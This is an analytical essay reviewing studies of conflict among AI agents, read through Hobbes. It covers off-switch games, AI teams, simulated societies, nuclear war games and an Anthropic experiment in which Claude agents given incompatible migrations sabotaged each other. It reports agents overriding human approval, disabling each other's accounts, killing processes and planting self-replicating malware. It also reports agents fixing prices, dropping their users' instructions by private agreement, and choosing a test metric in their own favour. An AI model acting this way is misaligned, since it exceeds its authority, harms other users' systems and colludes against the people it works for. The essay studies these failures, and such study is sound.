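These proofs concern danger in general. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) comes closer to Hobbes by studying corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. Each agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or shut itself down. Waiting is useful because the human knows whether the action would do good, but it can also do harm because the human sometimes makes mistakes. An agent therefore waits if it is unsure enough, and acts if it is confident that the action would do good.

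In the example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm gives 40% of its budget to A's campaign and 60% to B's. If the other agent shuts down, each prefers waiting (worth 0.49) to launching (worth 0.48). When both are active, they expect these payoffs, with A's listed first:

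| | B launches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.03 |
| **A waits** | −0.18 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.40 |

If both wait, A can raise its payoff slightly by launching, from 0.39 to 0.41. Once A launches, B also does better by launching, since it gets 0.10 instead of 0.03. A still prefers to launch when B does. So both override the human, and each expects less than if both had waited. They launch out of mistrust, since an agent that waits risks having the human run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

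Both agents have the same payoff, the firm's profit, and disagree only about which campaign is good. This is a purer case of diffidence, Hobbes's term for distrust, than his own, though the agents override the human rather than attack each other.

The margins are very thin because both agents in the example are close to the point where they would stop waiting even when alone. The result also depends on how their actions combine. If the value of running both campaigns were the sum of their separate values, agents that wait when alone would also wait together. Agrawal and colleagues say this additive case is the exception and that they found failures with many other ways of combining values. But their agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. According to the paper, letting them talk or take turns could make matters better or worse.

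In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with cooperating teams of the same model on 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks were to write business proposals and were based on cases in which US regulators had punished companies. One was to propose how a regional bank could raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. On average, the teams served the business goals better but scored lower on ethics.

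Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the difference. When an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. But for Claude Opus 4.1, about 78% of the difference remained after the researchers removed the refusals. They think agents with narrow jobs lost sight of the wider ethical limits, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. Human raters also found the difference. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a study in *Science Advances* in which groups of agents developed conventions nobody had given them, and takes it as evidence that a group can be biased even if none of its members is.

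Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why this happens and what prevents it. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but catching that many in the test set would have cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so they had to choose which goal to favour. A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent, by about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 35 for Opus 4.6 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task does little to predict the result on another.

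Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents working on one part of the program were less likely to test the whole, and more likely to ignore any problem they did find, explain it away or leave it to someone else. This may help keep the peace, because an agent that stays within its own files is unlikely to attack another agent's, but it also means that nobody deals with problems that affect the whole group.

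A group chat and reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap. The only reliable remedy for the sepsis task was to combine a written statement of the safety goals with one agent that was responsible for meeting them and could change any file. That agent is a small version of a common power, and giving it authority worked better than letting all the agents talk to each other. The teams contained no rivals, though, so the experiment tests only whether authority prevents neglect. Arbitrating between agents with conflicting orders would be harder.

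## What simulated societies and war games show

Hobbes's remedy for conflict was a ruler strong enough to stop it. Several teams have built small simulated worlds to see how language models behave with and without such a ruler. A program keeps track of the world, describes it to each model in words and carries out the action the model chooses. An agent that robs its neighbour only changes some numbers in the program, so researchers can let the agents behave as badly as they choose and rerun the same conflict dozens of times. However, the agents may be acting out a story.

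### Nine agents with food and land

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first direct test of Hobbes's argument with language models. Its nine agents all run on GPT-3.5. Each starts with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and eats one unit of food a day. Once a day, each agent can farm, trade, rob or donate. Farming produces food equal to the agent's land times a random number between 0 and 1. Each agent's prompt lists the last 30 actions it took part in.

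The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength_A − strength_B)).

The agents' strengths average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an agent with a strength of 0.9 beats one with 0.5 only about 60% of the time. The simulation therefore assumes, as Hobbes does, that individuals are roughly equal.

A victim that concedes permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. It can no longer refuse the robber anything or act against it, and in return the robber should protect it from others. If the robber later concedes to a third agent, all its subordinates come under that agent too. Dai and colleagues call each submission a social contract, and say a commonwealth exists once every agent answers to the same ruler.

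All four baseline runs ended that way. In one, robberies made up more than 60% of actions at first, and a single ruler had emerged by day 21. The table gives average shares of all actions over 85 runs, including runs where the researchers changed the settings.

| Action | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
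| Offer to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Offer that the other agent accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

No agent donated anything. The agents offered more trades under a ruler, but they accepted about 33% of offers before and 30% after, so the peace doesn't seem to have made them more trusting.

The numbers for aggressiveness and greed in each agent's prompt made little difference to any of this, and neither did running 5 or 15 agents instead of 9. Memory mattered more. The agents normally took 21 days to settle under one ruler, but they took more than 90 on average when they remembered only the previous day. When the researchers wiped an agent's memory each time its rank changed, settling took 36 days, though the agents also robbed each other less.

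### How much the prompt had already decided

The prompt contains all three of Hobbes's causes of quarrel, which are competition, distrust and glory. It describes each agent as self-centred and free of ethical constraints, and adds that robbery often brings more food and status than farming. It says that knowing little about the others "makes you feel suspicious". It also ranks glory above self-preservation, and tells the agent it would rather die than suffer slander. An agent with less than one unit of food gets a direct order to rob somebody.

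Hunger doesn't explain much of the robbery. An agent with 10 units of land gets 5 units of food from an average day's farming and eats only one. One day in ten it harvests less than it eats, but it starts with some food stored. Until it loses most of its land, it can live comfortably without robbing anyone.

Another result suggests that the prompt led the agents to rob. Dai and colleagues varied top-p, a setting that limits a model to its most probable words. When they set it to 0.5, the agents did nothing except rob and resist. The researchers had written the prompts so that the most probable answer would also be the most rational one.

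The set-up also explains much of the later peace. The prompt tells a victim to concede only after losing to the same robber many times, and an agent with a one-day memory can't know whether it has. That probably explains why short memories delayed the commonwealth. Under the rules, the process can end only with a single ruler. Each submission merges two groups and nothing can split a group again, so eight submissions are enough to put nine agents under one ruler. Since subordinates can't resist their ruler, some of the fall in violence follows automatically.

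The simulation meets the conditions for Hobbesian dynamics that concern targets and retaliation, but fails the condition that nobody instructed the hostility. It also tested only one model, which is now very old. Dai and colleagues claim only a "structurally Hobbesian dynamic" rather than a full reconstruction of Hobbes's psychology. The study shows that language models can act out Hobbes's argument consistently once someone has given them the motives, but it can't show whether they would have those motives otherwise.

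### Threats to safety and threats to values

Hobbes's agents fear for their lives and possessions, but people also fight when they think someone is attacking their way of life. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, tried to separate these two fears. They simulated a town of 25 characters with jobs and personalities, and split them at random into Group A and Group B. For three simulated days, the program repeatedly added statements to what each agent perceived and remembered. These included claims that the other group threatened its safety and resources, and claims that the other group threatened its values and traditions. The researchers call the first realistic threat and the second symbolic threat.

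The researchers ran the simulated town ten times with neither threat, ten times with each one alone and ten times with both. They fitted a statistical model to the hourly rate of hostile acts. Realistic threat (to an agent's safety) had a coefficient of 0.33 and symbolic threat (to its group's values) had one of 0.16, with an adjustment of −0.15 when both were present. The model uses a logarithmic scale, so if it codes each threat as absent or present, realistic threat raised the rate of hostile acts by about 39%, symbolic threat by about 17%, and both together by about 40%. Symbolic threat therefore added almost nothing when realistic threat was already present.

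Symbolic threat led to hostility almost entirely by making agents favour their own group, while realistic threat also led to it directly. But steering the model internally towards symbolic threat increased hostility slightly more than steering it towards realistic threat. Both effects were much smaller than the effect of steering it towards hostility itself.

Friendly contact between the groups was followed by less hostility over the next hour, even while the program kept inserting threats. The contact wasn't randomly assigned, so the more peaceful agents may have sought it out. Hateful language didn't predict hostile acts in the next hour, which is a reason to give hostile words little weight as evidence. But the line between words and acts is blurry here, because the researchers' example of a hostile act is a man interrupting a meeting to shout about the other group.

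A further 160 runs changed the layout of the town. When a group of 20 and a group of 5 lived in separate areas, the larger group committed most of the hostile acts. The agents had no information about the group sizes, so their circumstances alone must have produced the pattern.

The study is good evidence of how agents act on mistrust, but the researchers supplied the mistrust and constantly renewed it, so the study doesn't show whether mistrust would arise without that prompting. The choice of model limits it even more. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small, which has relatively light safety training, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either showed no hostility in preliminary tests or refused to take part. The paper gives few details of those tests, but they may matter more than the 200 full runs to a reader interested in finished assistants, because the same threats that made Mistral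 Small hostile apparently didn't make the other two models hostile.

### Sharing a fishery

Agents can ruin each other without attacking anyone, by taking too much of a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim in 2024 to study this. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The pool holds up to 100 units of a resource such as fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent privately chooses how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 100 units, but if it falls below 5 the pool collapses. Between rounds, the agents learn what everyone took and can negotiate. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups in the original study failed to preserve the resource, so being able to negotiate was evidently not enough.

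Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested newer models on a similar game and added a ruler. Four agents share a pool worth $120, which also doubles after each round, and each can take up to $30 per round. For every $3 an agent takes, it gains one point, but all four agents lose 0.75 of a point because less is left in the pool, so the taker has a net gain of 0.25 in that round. The pool is gone after one round if all four take the maximum, but it lasts indefinitely if each takes $15.

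In some versions, one agent, either a boss or a king, moves last, after seeing what the others took. A boss has the same $30 limit as everyone else, but a king can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table shows how many runs out of five lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
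|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal agents did very well, but this may not be progress since 2024, because the two games have different payoffs and limits. Rulers did badly, and the more a ruler took, the sooner the pool collapsed. Even the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 were patient rather than generous. In the successful runs that Borah examined, they took little until the last round, when the pool no longer had to last, and then took a large share. Letting the king make announcements didn't help and may have made things slightly worse, though five runs per version are too few to be sure.

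Borah's king failed where the ruler in *Artificial Leviathan* brought peace, but the two had different powers. Borah's king can take whatever he likes, but unlike Hobbes's sovereign, he can't punish an agent that takes too much and doesn't have to protect anyone. We therefore can't infer much from his failure about whether an arbiter would help. A leader chosen by the group might behave differently from both rulers. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that leadership can improve how a group of agents deliberates about a shared resource.

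In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for overfishing, move resources from one agent to another, or expel an agent. In the harshest setting, the harvest alone can't support all five. The agents readily drafted expulsion rules but almost always voted them down, even though some of these rules would have saved the group.

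This is some evidence that the agents showed restraint under real scarcity, even though they had the means to get rid of each other. The voting may partly explain the restraint, because a single hostile agent couldn't expel anyone. Agents did sometimes sacrifice others or themselves, and the researchers could make this more or less likely.

Overfishing is poor evidence of hostility. An agent that takes too many fish harms the others, but it would take just as many if the others fished in a separate pond. *Draining the Energy Commons* treats such overuse as a coordination failure.

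### Simulated nuclear crises

War games, by contrast, are about hostility from the start. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of the models escalated, often suddenly. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario.

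*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested the same idea with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The action didn't have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew.

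| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played a side only 14 times, so 7% is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions on those turns. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a small gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The models de-escalated only by fighting less hard. This pattern would matter a great deal if it carried over to agents on a shared server, because a truce often requires concessions.

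Talking did little to calm these crises. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other backed down only 25% of the time. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, which made it look trustworthy, but it often went further once the crisis became serious. Payne also suggests that trust can speed up a war, because a game between two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. But he ran only one game of each model against itself, and two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns.

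GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won most of its games. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. Still, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought the model was almost a pacifist.

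Jensen and colleagues asked many more questions, and simpler ones. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied them to make 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on each of eight models. In the scenarios about escalation, the model advises a country in a crisis and picks one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

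These figures are much lower than Payne's, even though both studies included GPT-5.2. Part of the difference comes from counting nuclear use over a whole game rather than a single decision. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 16 turns, and a player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games. Much of the difference remains unexplained. Payne's models also faced an opponent that could retaliate, sometimes had a deadline, and had many more nuclear options. Some of the increase may come from interaction, which a single question can't capture, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

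Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched in only 43% of the escalation cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the most aggressive models, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers, which is closer to inconsistency than to a warlike disposition. The answers also depended on the options offered. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

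As evidence about hostility between agents, both studies have the same weakness as the invented war game discussed earlier, because the prompt encourages escalation. Payne's games contain opponents, retaliation and escalation by all three models, but a model may treat a fictional missile very differently from a command that would delete a colleague's files. The results are more useful to a government considering asking a language model for advice in a crisis, since that use would closely resemble the test.

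### When the result matches a famous theory

Dai and colleagues found that their agents behaved as Hobbes predicted, and Payne found support for several classic theories of nuclear strategy. This agreement would be impressive if the agents had never encountered the theories. But *Leviathan* is freely available online, along with centuries of commentary and many student essays. A model that has learned to continue such text could produce a war of all against all, followed by a sovereign, by repeating the familiar story. If an agent that reasons from its situation and an agent that repeats the story are equally likely to produce this result, the result doesn't favour either explanation.

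Payne says that some of Gemini's reasoning could have come straight from *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book by the strategist Thomas Schelling about the uses of threats, and Gemini may well have drawn on the book. Payne also argues that the models worked out the logic of the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder" from the situation itself. He didn't explain the theory in his prompts, but he did use the phrases "escalation control" and "action rung", which might be enough to trigger what a model had learned about it in training.

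Sometimes the scenario also contains the theory. Power transition theory holds that a rising country may attack because it thinks its opportunity won't last. The models reasoned this way in every game of that type, which Payne counts as support for the theory. But in one of those games, Claude wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

The clearest sign that the models draw on what they have read comes from an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, who kept their scenarios the same and changed only which country the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. When they advised China, a quarter of the answers in one sample mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Some of these differences may be sensible, because countries do have different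 policies. Still, a threefold difference from changing only the country supports the view that text about human conflict affects what a model does when the prompt is related to it.

Simulations can also agree with conflicting theories. Borah's equal agents mostly preserved their pool without a ruler, which fits Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can often manage shared resources by themselves. Hobbes would have expected them to need a sovereign. Dai's team built its simulation around Hobbes, while Borah adapted an experiment that Ostrom helped to design, and each got a result that fit the views of the thinker they drew on.

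One way around the problem is to use agents that aren't trained on text. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, did this five years before *Artificial Leviathan*. Long used Q-learning, in which a program starts with no prior knowledge and learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action brings in each situation. Such programs often fail to cooperate when betrayal is rewarded in the short run. Long added a majority vote, a sovereign that changes the programs' rewards, and the ability to take account of how opponents learn. With these additions, the programs learned to cooperate in a game modelled on Hobbes's state of nature.

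The agents couldn't have learned this from *Leviathan*, so the result is cleaner evidence that changing the rewards can produce peace. But Long had read *Leviathan* and based the sovereign on it, so the thesis doesn't show that agents would invent a sovereign themselves.

With language models, a researcher could instead test the effects of the wording and the situation separately. One version would keep Hobbes's situation but disguise it, for example as a dispute over printer queues, with no mention of land, robbery or glory. Another would keep the talk of war and sovereigns but set the payoffs so that striking first never brings an advantage. An agent should fight more in the second version if it is repeating a familiar story, and more in the first if it is responding to its situation.

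## What happened when agents were given incompatible tasks

An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 comes close to the disguised version of Hobbes's situation. Three agents were in a conflict they couldn't all win, each had the power to shut the others out, and there was no arbiter. The job was ordinary programming, and the published account mentions nothing about war or survival in the instructions.

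### Three migrations of one program

In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running coding agents. Each copy had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. A fourth held the backend of an application (the part that runs on a server), which was written in the programming language Python. One agent had instructions to migrate this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

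Problems began when the agents interfered with each other's versions. Each agent could see that something was undoing its work, but not why. According to Anthropic, every model quickly assumed that the others were impeding it on purpose. Each agent was only following its own instructions. In terms of the earlier calculation about lost work and sabotage, the agents gave too little weight to an innocent explanation.

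The agents then attacked each other. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly ended competing processes, and installed malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. The attacks also made the original mistake harder to correct, because agents that had wrongly suspected sabotage at first were later right to suspect it.

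The researchers sorted the endings into four kinds:

| Ending | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out, for example by revoking their access |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

How episodes ended depended heavily on the model, and the differences are too large to be luck. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

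In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They wrote apologies in text files or in the notes that programmers attach to their changes. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly".

Anthropic suspects that agents are more likely to make peace if they consider what the others are thinking and how they'll react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do, and if they have the judgment to stop and ask a human when their instructions turn out to be ambiguous. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either. Researchers could test the first by telling Opus 4.6 at the start that other agents may have conflicting instructions and seeing whether it makes peace more often. Mythos 5's record could also have other explanations.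 Anthropic may have trained it to cooperate, or the model may have suspected a test, since it was better than its predecessor at telling real records from synthetic ones.

### Peace after a lockout

The truce rate describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then gave the others their access back and agreed to a truce. These runs count as truces, just like a run in which the agents compare instructions after ten minutes and no agent loses access. Anthropic says Mythos-class models "often" locked out the others before resolving the conflict, but doesn't give a number.

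On a live system, the difference would matter a lot. An agent locked out for an hour can't fix a fault during that time, and its user may not know why. To judge how much harm a model does, you'd want to know the share of episodes in which any agent was locked out, how long the lockouts lasted, and how much of the damage the agents repaired. A model with a truce rate of 98% could have a lockout rate anywhere from zero to nearly 100%.

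The reversals still give evidence about why the agents attacked. An agent that has locked out both its rivals has won and can finish its migration undisturbed. If it had wanted to defeat the others, or cared only about its task, it would have no reason to let them back in. Letting them back in makes more sense if it had locked them out to stop the damage long enough to sort out the dispute, or out of fear, which is also why Hobbes's modest man strikes first.

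SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* concludes that capability and cooperative behaviour don't automatically improve together. Anthropic says much the same, and adds that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. In Anthropic's results, however, Mythos 5 had a far better truce rate than the oldest models, so at least one kind of cooperation did improve in a newer model. The published results don't show whether the newer models also did less harm before reaching a truce.

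### Settling the dispute with a tournament

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 ended the conflict in an unusual way, by proposing a tournament. They measured how well the application performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase.

In one example, the Rust agent proposed that everyone agree on an objective criterion they could all check. According to its log, it expected Rust to win and described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure for the result it gives.

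This kind of bias is hard to detect because each measure can be reasonable. Suppose there are five sensible ways to compare the three versions, including speed, memory use and how easily a new programmer could change the code, and Rust is best on two of them. An agent that favors Rust can win every time if it chooses the measure, and nobody will find anything wrong with the test. The other agents could have protected themselves by asking for several measures or by having somebody else choose.

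The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up their users' tasks. They kept the agreement, which might have surprised Hobbes, who thought that promises with no force behind them were only words. But the agents still had the means to fight, so the prospect of more lockouts may have helped hold them to it.

The users did less well. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the agents dropped two of the three instructions in an agreement they made among themselves. A user might have wanted TypeScript because the rest of their team's software uses it, and a speed test wouldn't measure that. Agents that stopped and asked for a human left the decision to someone who could find out such reasons. A tournament is peaceful, but it comes close to collusion because the agents cooperate at the expense of people who aren't present.

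### Flooding, defection and price-fixing

The same publication includes several experiments in which agents did damage without attacking each other. These experiments are useful for comparison because the agents were also versions of Claude.

The job-queue run with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs had about 20,500 requests per accepted job. This could happen without any ill will. Suppose ten agents each send one request per second, and the system picks requests at random (the number of agents and the selection rule are invented). Each agent gets a tenth of the jobs. If one agent starts sending 30 requests per second, it sends 30 out of every 39 and gets 77% of the jobs. Once the others do the same, each is back to a tenth, but the system now handles 300 requests per second instead of ten. An agent can take part in this without knowing that the others exist. Anthropic suggests a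 shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but says that whether it works depends on the prompt and on the model's willingness to collaborate.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk but all defected at the same time. This result is harder to classify. Defecting means gaining at the other player's expense, so it looks more like hostility than flooding a queue does. Anthropic treats it as a failure caused by conformity. Copies that reason alike may all defect in the same round, even if none of them distrusts the others. Each agent could also have defected because it feared the others were about to defect. A researcher could separate greed from fear by pairing an agent with a scripted partner and telling it, truthfully, that the partner always cooperates. A frightened agent should then cooperate, while a greedy one would still defect.

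In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. In the textbook version, all customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price falls to the wholesale cost, which was 10 in this experiment. Suppose four sellers all charge 14 and share 100 customers equally. Each makes 25 × 4 = 100 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets every customer and makes 399 that round, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10. If all four had kept charging 14, it would have made 400 by the end of the fourth round.

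The agents saw this almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. They soon agreed on minimum prices. In the migration experiment, by contrast, no agreement could give all three agents what they wanted. Agents built on Claude can reach an agreement very quickly when it would benefit all of them, even if it harms the customers.

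In another experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. A swarm of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests, which are proposals to change the shared code, and a swarm of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980. Few went into the game. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

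Anthropic mentions no sabotage in the game experiment, although all five models in it also took part in the migration experiment. In the game, an agent whose proposal conflicted with another's could drop it and work on something else, and an agent that wanted to avoid trouble could keep to its own files. An agent couldn't have completed a migration by doing either. The game agents also had a shared goal and a forum, so we can't say which difference explains the lack of reported sabotage, but the comparison suggests that the situation contributed a great deal to the fighting in the migration experiment.

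Other researchers have found coordination failures in coding agents without any sign of hostility. In *CooperBench*, a benchmark for cooperation between coding agents, the success rate was on average 30% lower when agents worked together than when they worked alone. The agents sent vague or inaccurate messages, broke their commitments and had mistaken expectations about each other's plans. Agents in the migration experiment also had mistaken expectations, but they concluded that someone was deliberately trying to stop them.

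### What the researchers decided in advance

The migration experiment is better evidence of Hobbesian dynamics than any of the simulated societies or war games. Nobody told the agents to attack each other, as Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) emphasises. They aimed their attacks at other agents, their logs show that they were protecting their work from interference, and they kept attacking as the others responded. In many episodes they had hours to stop. This satisfies all four conditions for Hobbesian dynamics, and the agents could not expect any common power to step in.

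However, the researchers built much of this into the experiment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that they supplied both the contradictory tasks and the administrator rights, and argues that the two rarely occur together in normal use. On this view, the experiment is a stress test, which can show how a conflict escalates and ends but not how often one would start. The 98% is a share of conflicts that the researchers had arranged, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fight or make peace in real deployments. The essay also criticises the company for publishing no formal paper, appendix or code, and for not describing the real case that inspired the design. (The company's monitoring of Mythos 5 did find one incident of agents killing each other's processes.)

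The design forced the agents to compete, but not to interpret unexpected changes as sabotage. Each had its own machine, so it could have finished its version there and asked who should choose between the two versions. It could also have left a note on the shared machine as soon as something changed unexpectedly. The agents' readiness to assume bad intentions is therefore the most interesting result, and the closest to what Hobbes meant by diffidence.

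Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, thinks that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands "the intent or authority of the other". Authority matters as well as intent because, even if the Rust agent had known exactly what the TypeScript agent was trying to do, it would still have needed to know whose user was entitled to decide.

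Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act. This is true of the migration experiment, where fights broke out consistently, but it's less convincing as a general rule. Agents in the simulated fishery also had competing interests and could expel each other, but they almost always voted against it. Kevin Surace, head of the security company Token, said the lesson is not that AI suddenly became evil. Most of these commentators work for companies that sell security products, and they were responding to the published account rather than the full logs.

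To find out what caused the fighting, the researchers would have had to vary the conditions. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies a similar situation, in which coding agents work for different programmers and may not know about each other. It separates four things that an experimenter can change: when the agents act, what they can see of each other's work, whether they can communicate, and how their changes become one program. As far as its account shows, Anthropic changed only the model. These comparisons would have helped:

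| Change to the experiment | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Give all three agents the same target language | Whether getting in each other's way is enough to start a fight |
| Tell the agents about each other at the start | Whether the suspicion comes from ignorance |
| Give them a message channel | Whether they talk before they attack |
| Remove their power to lock each other out | Whether they attack because they fear a lockout |
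| Have a person answer their requests for help | Whether a common power ends the conflict sooner |

The experiment also tested only one situation. Running it 120 times makes the results for that situation precise, but doesn't show whether agents would fight over a calendar or a budget. The experiment didn't vary the training data either, so it can't show how much the human conflict in that data contributed. All the models presumably learned from a great deal of it, yet some models' disputes usually ended in force or stalemate and one model's almost always ended in a truce, so training on human conflict doesn't by itself determine how a model's disputes end.

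Finally, all the agents were versions of Claude, and each episode used three copies of one model. As noted earlier, copies can make correlated mistakes. In *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by Hyrax, which sells code checking, former Amazon Web Services deputy security chief Merritt Baer warns that ten agents running on the same model may be ten opportunities for the same failure. A group of different models might avoid this problem, or its members might have more trouble understanding each other.

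### Models from other developers

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the migration experiment. The closest follow-up, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It isn't fully independent, because Lampinen works at Anthropic and the other two did the research through its fellowship programme.

In one of their four environments, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent with a queue of jobs to run overnight. The agents share a budget that is too small for all the jobs. They can message each other and stop or shrink each other's jobs. They can also compromise by running the most important jobs first, whereas the agents in the migration experiment had no equivalent way to compromise.

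The GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode and Claude Opus 5 never did. These counts depend on Sonnet 5's judgement of whether there was consent, although it was one of the tested models.

These actions, taken by models from other developers, were forceful but may not have been hostile. The group usually did better in episodes with this kind of interference than in episodes of the same scenario without it. An agent that stops a colleague's trivial job so that an urgent one can finish may be doing what a sensible manager would do. The study also reports no cycle of retaliation like the one in the migration experiment.

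A change of task could reverse a ranking of models by hostility. Here the GPT agents interfered often and Opus 5 left everyone's jobs alone, but in the vending-machine contest Opus 5 broke far more truces than a GPT model did. The results therefore don't show that Claude models are generally more peaceful.

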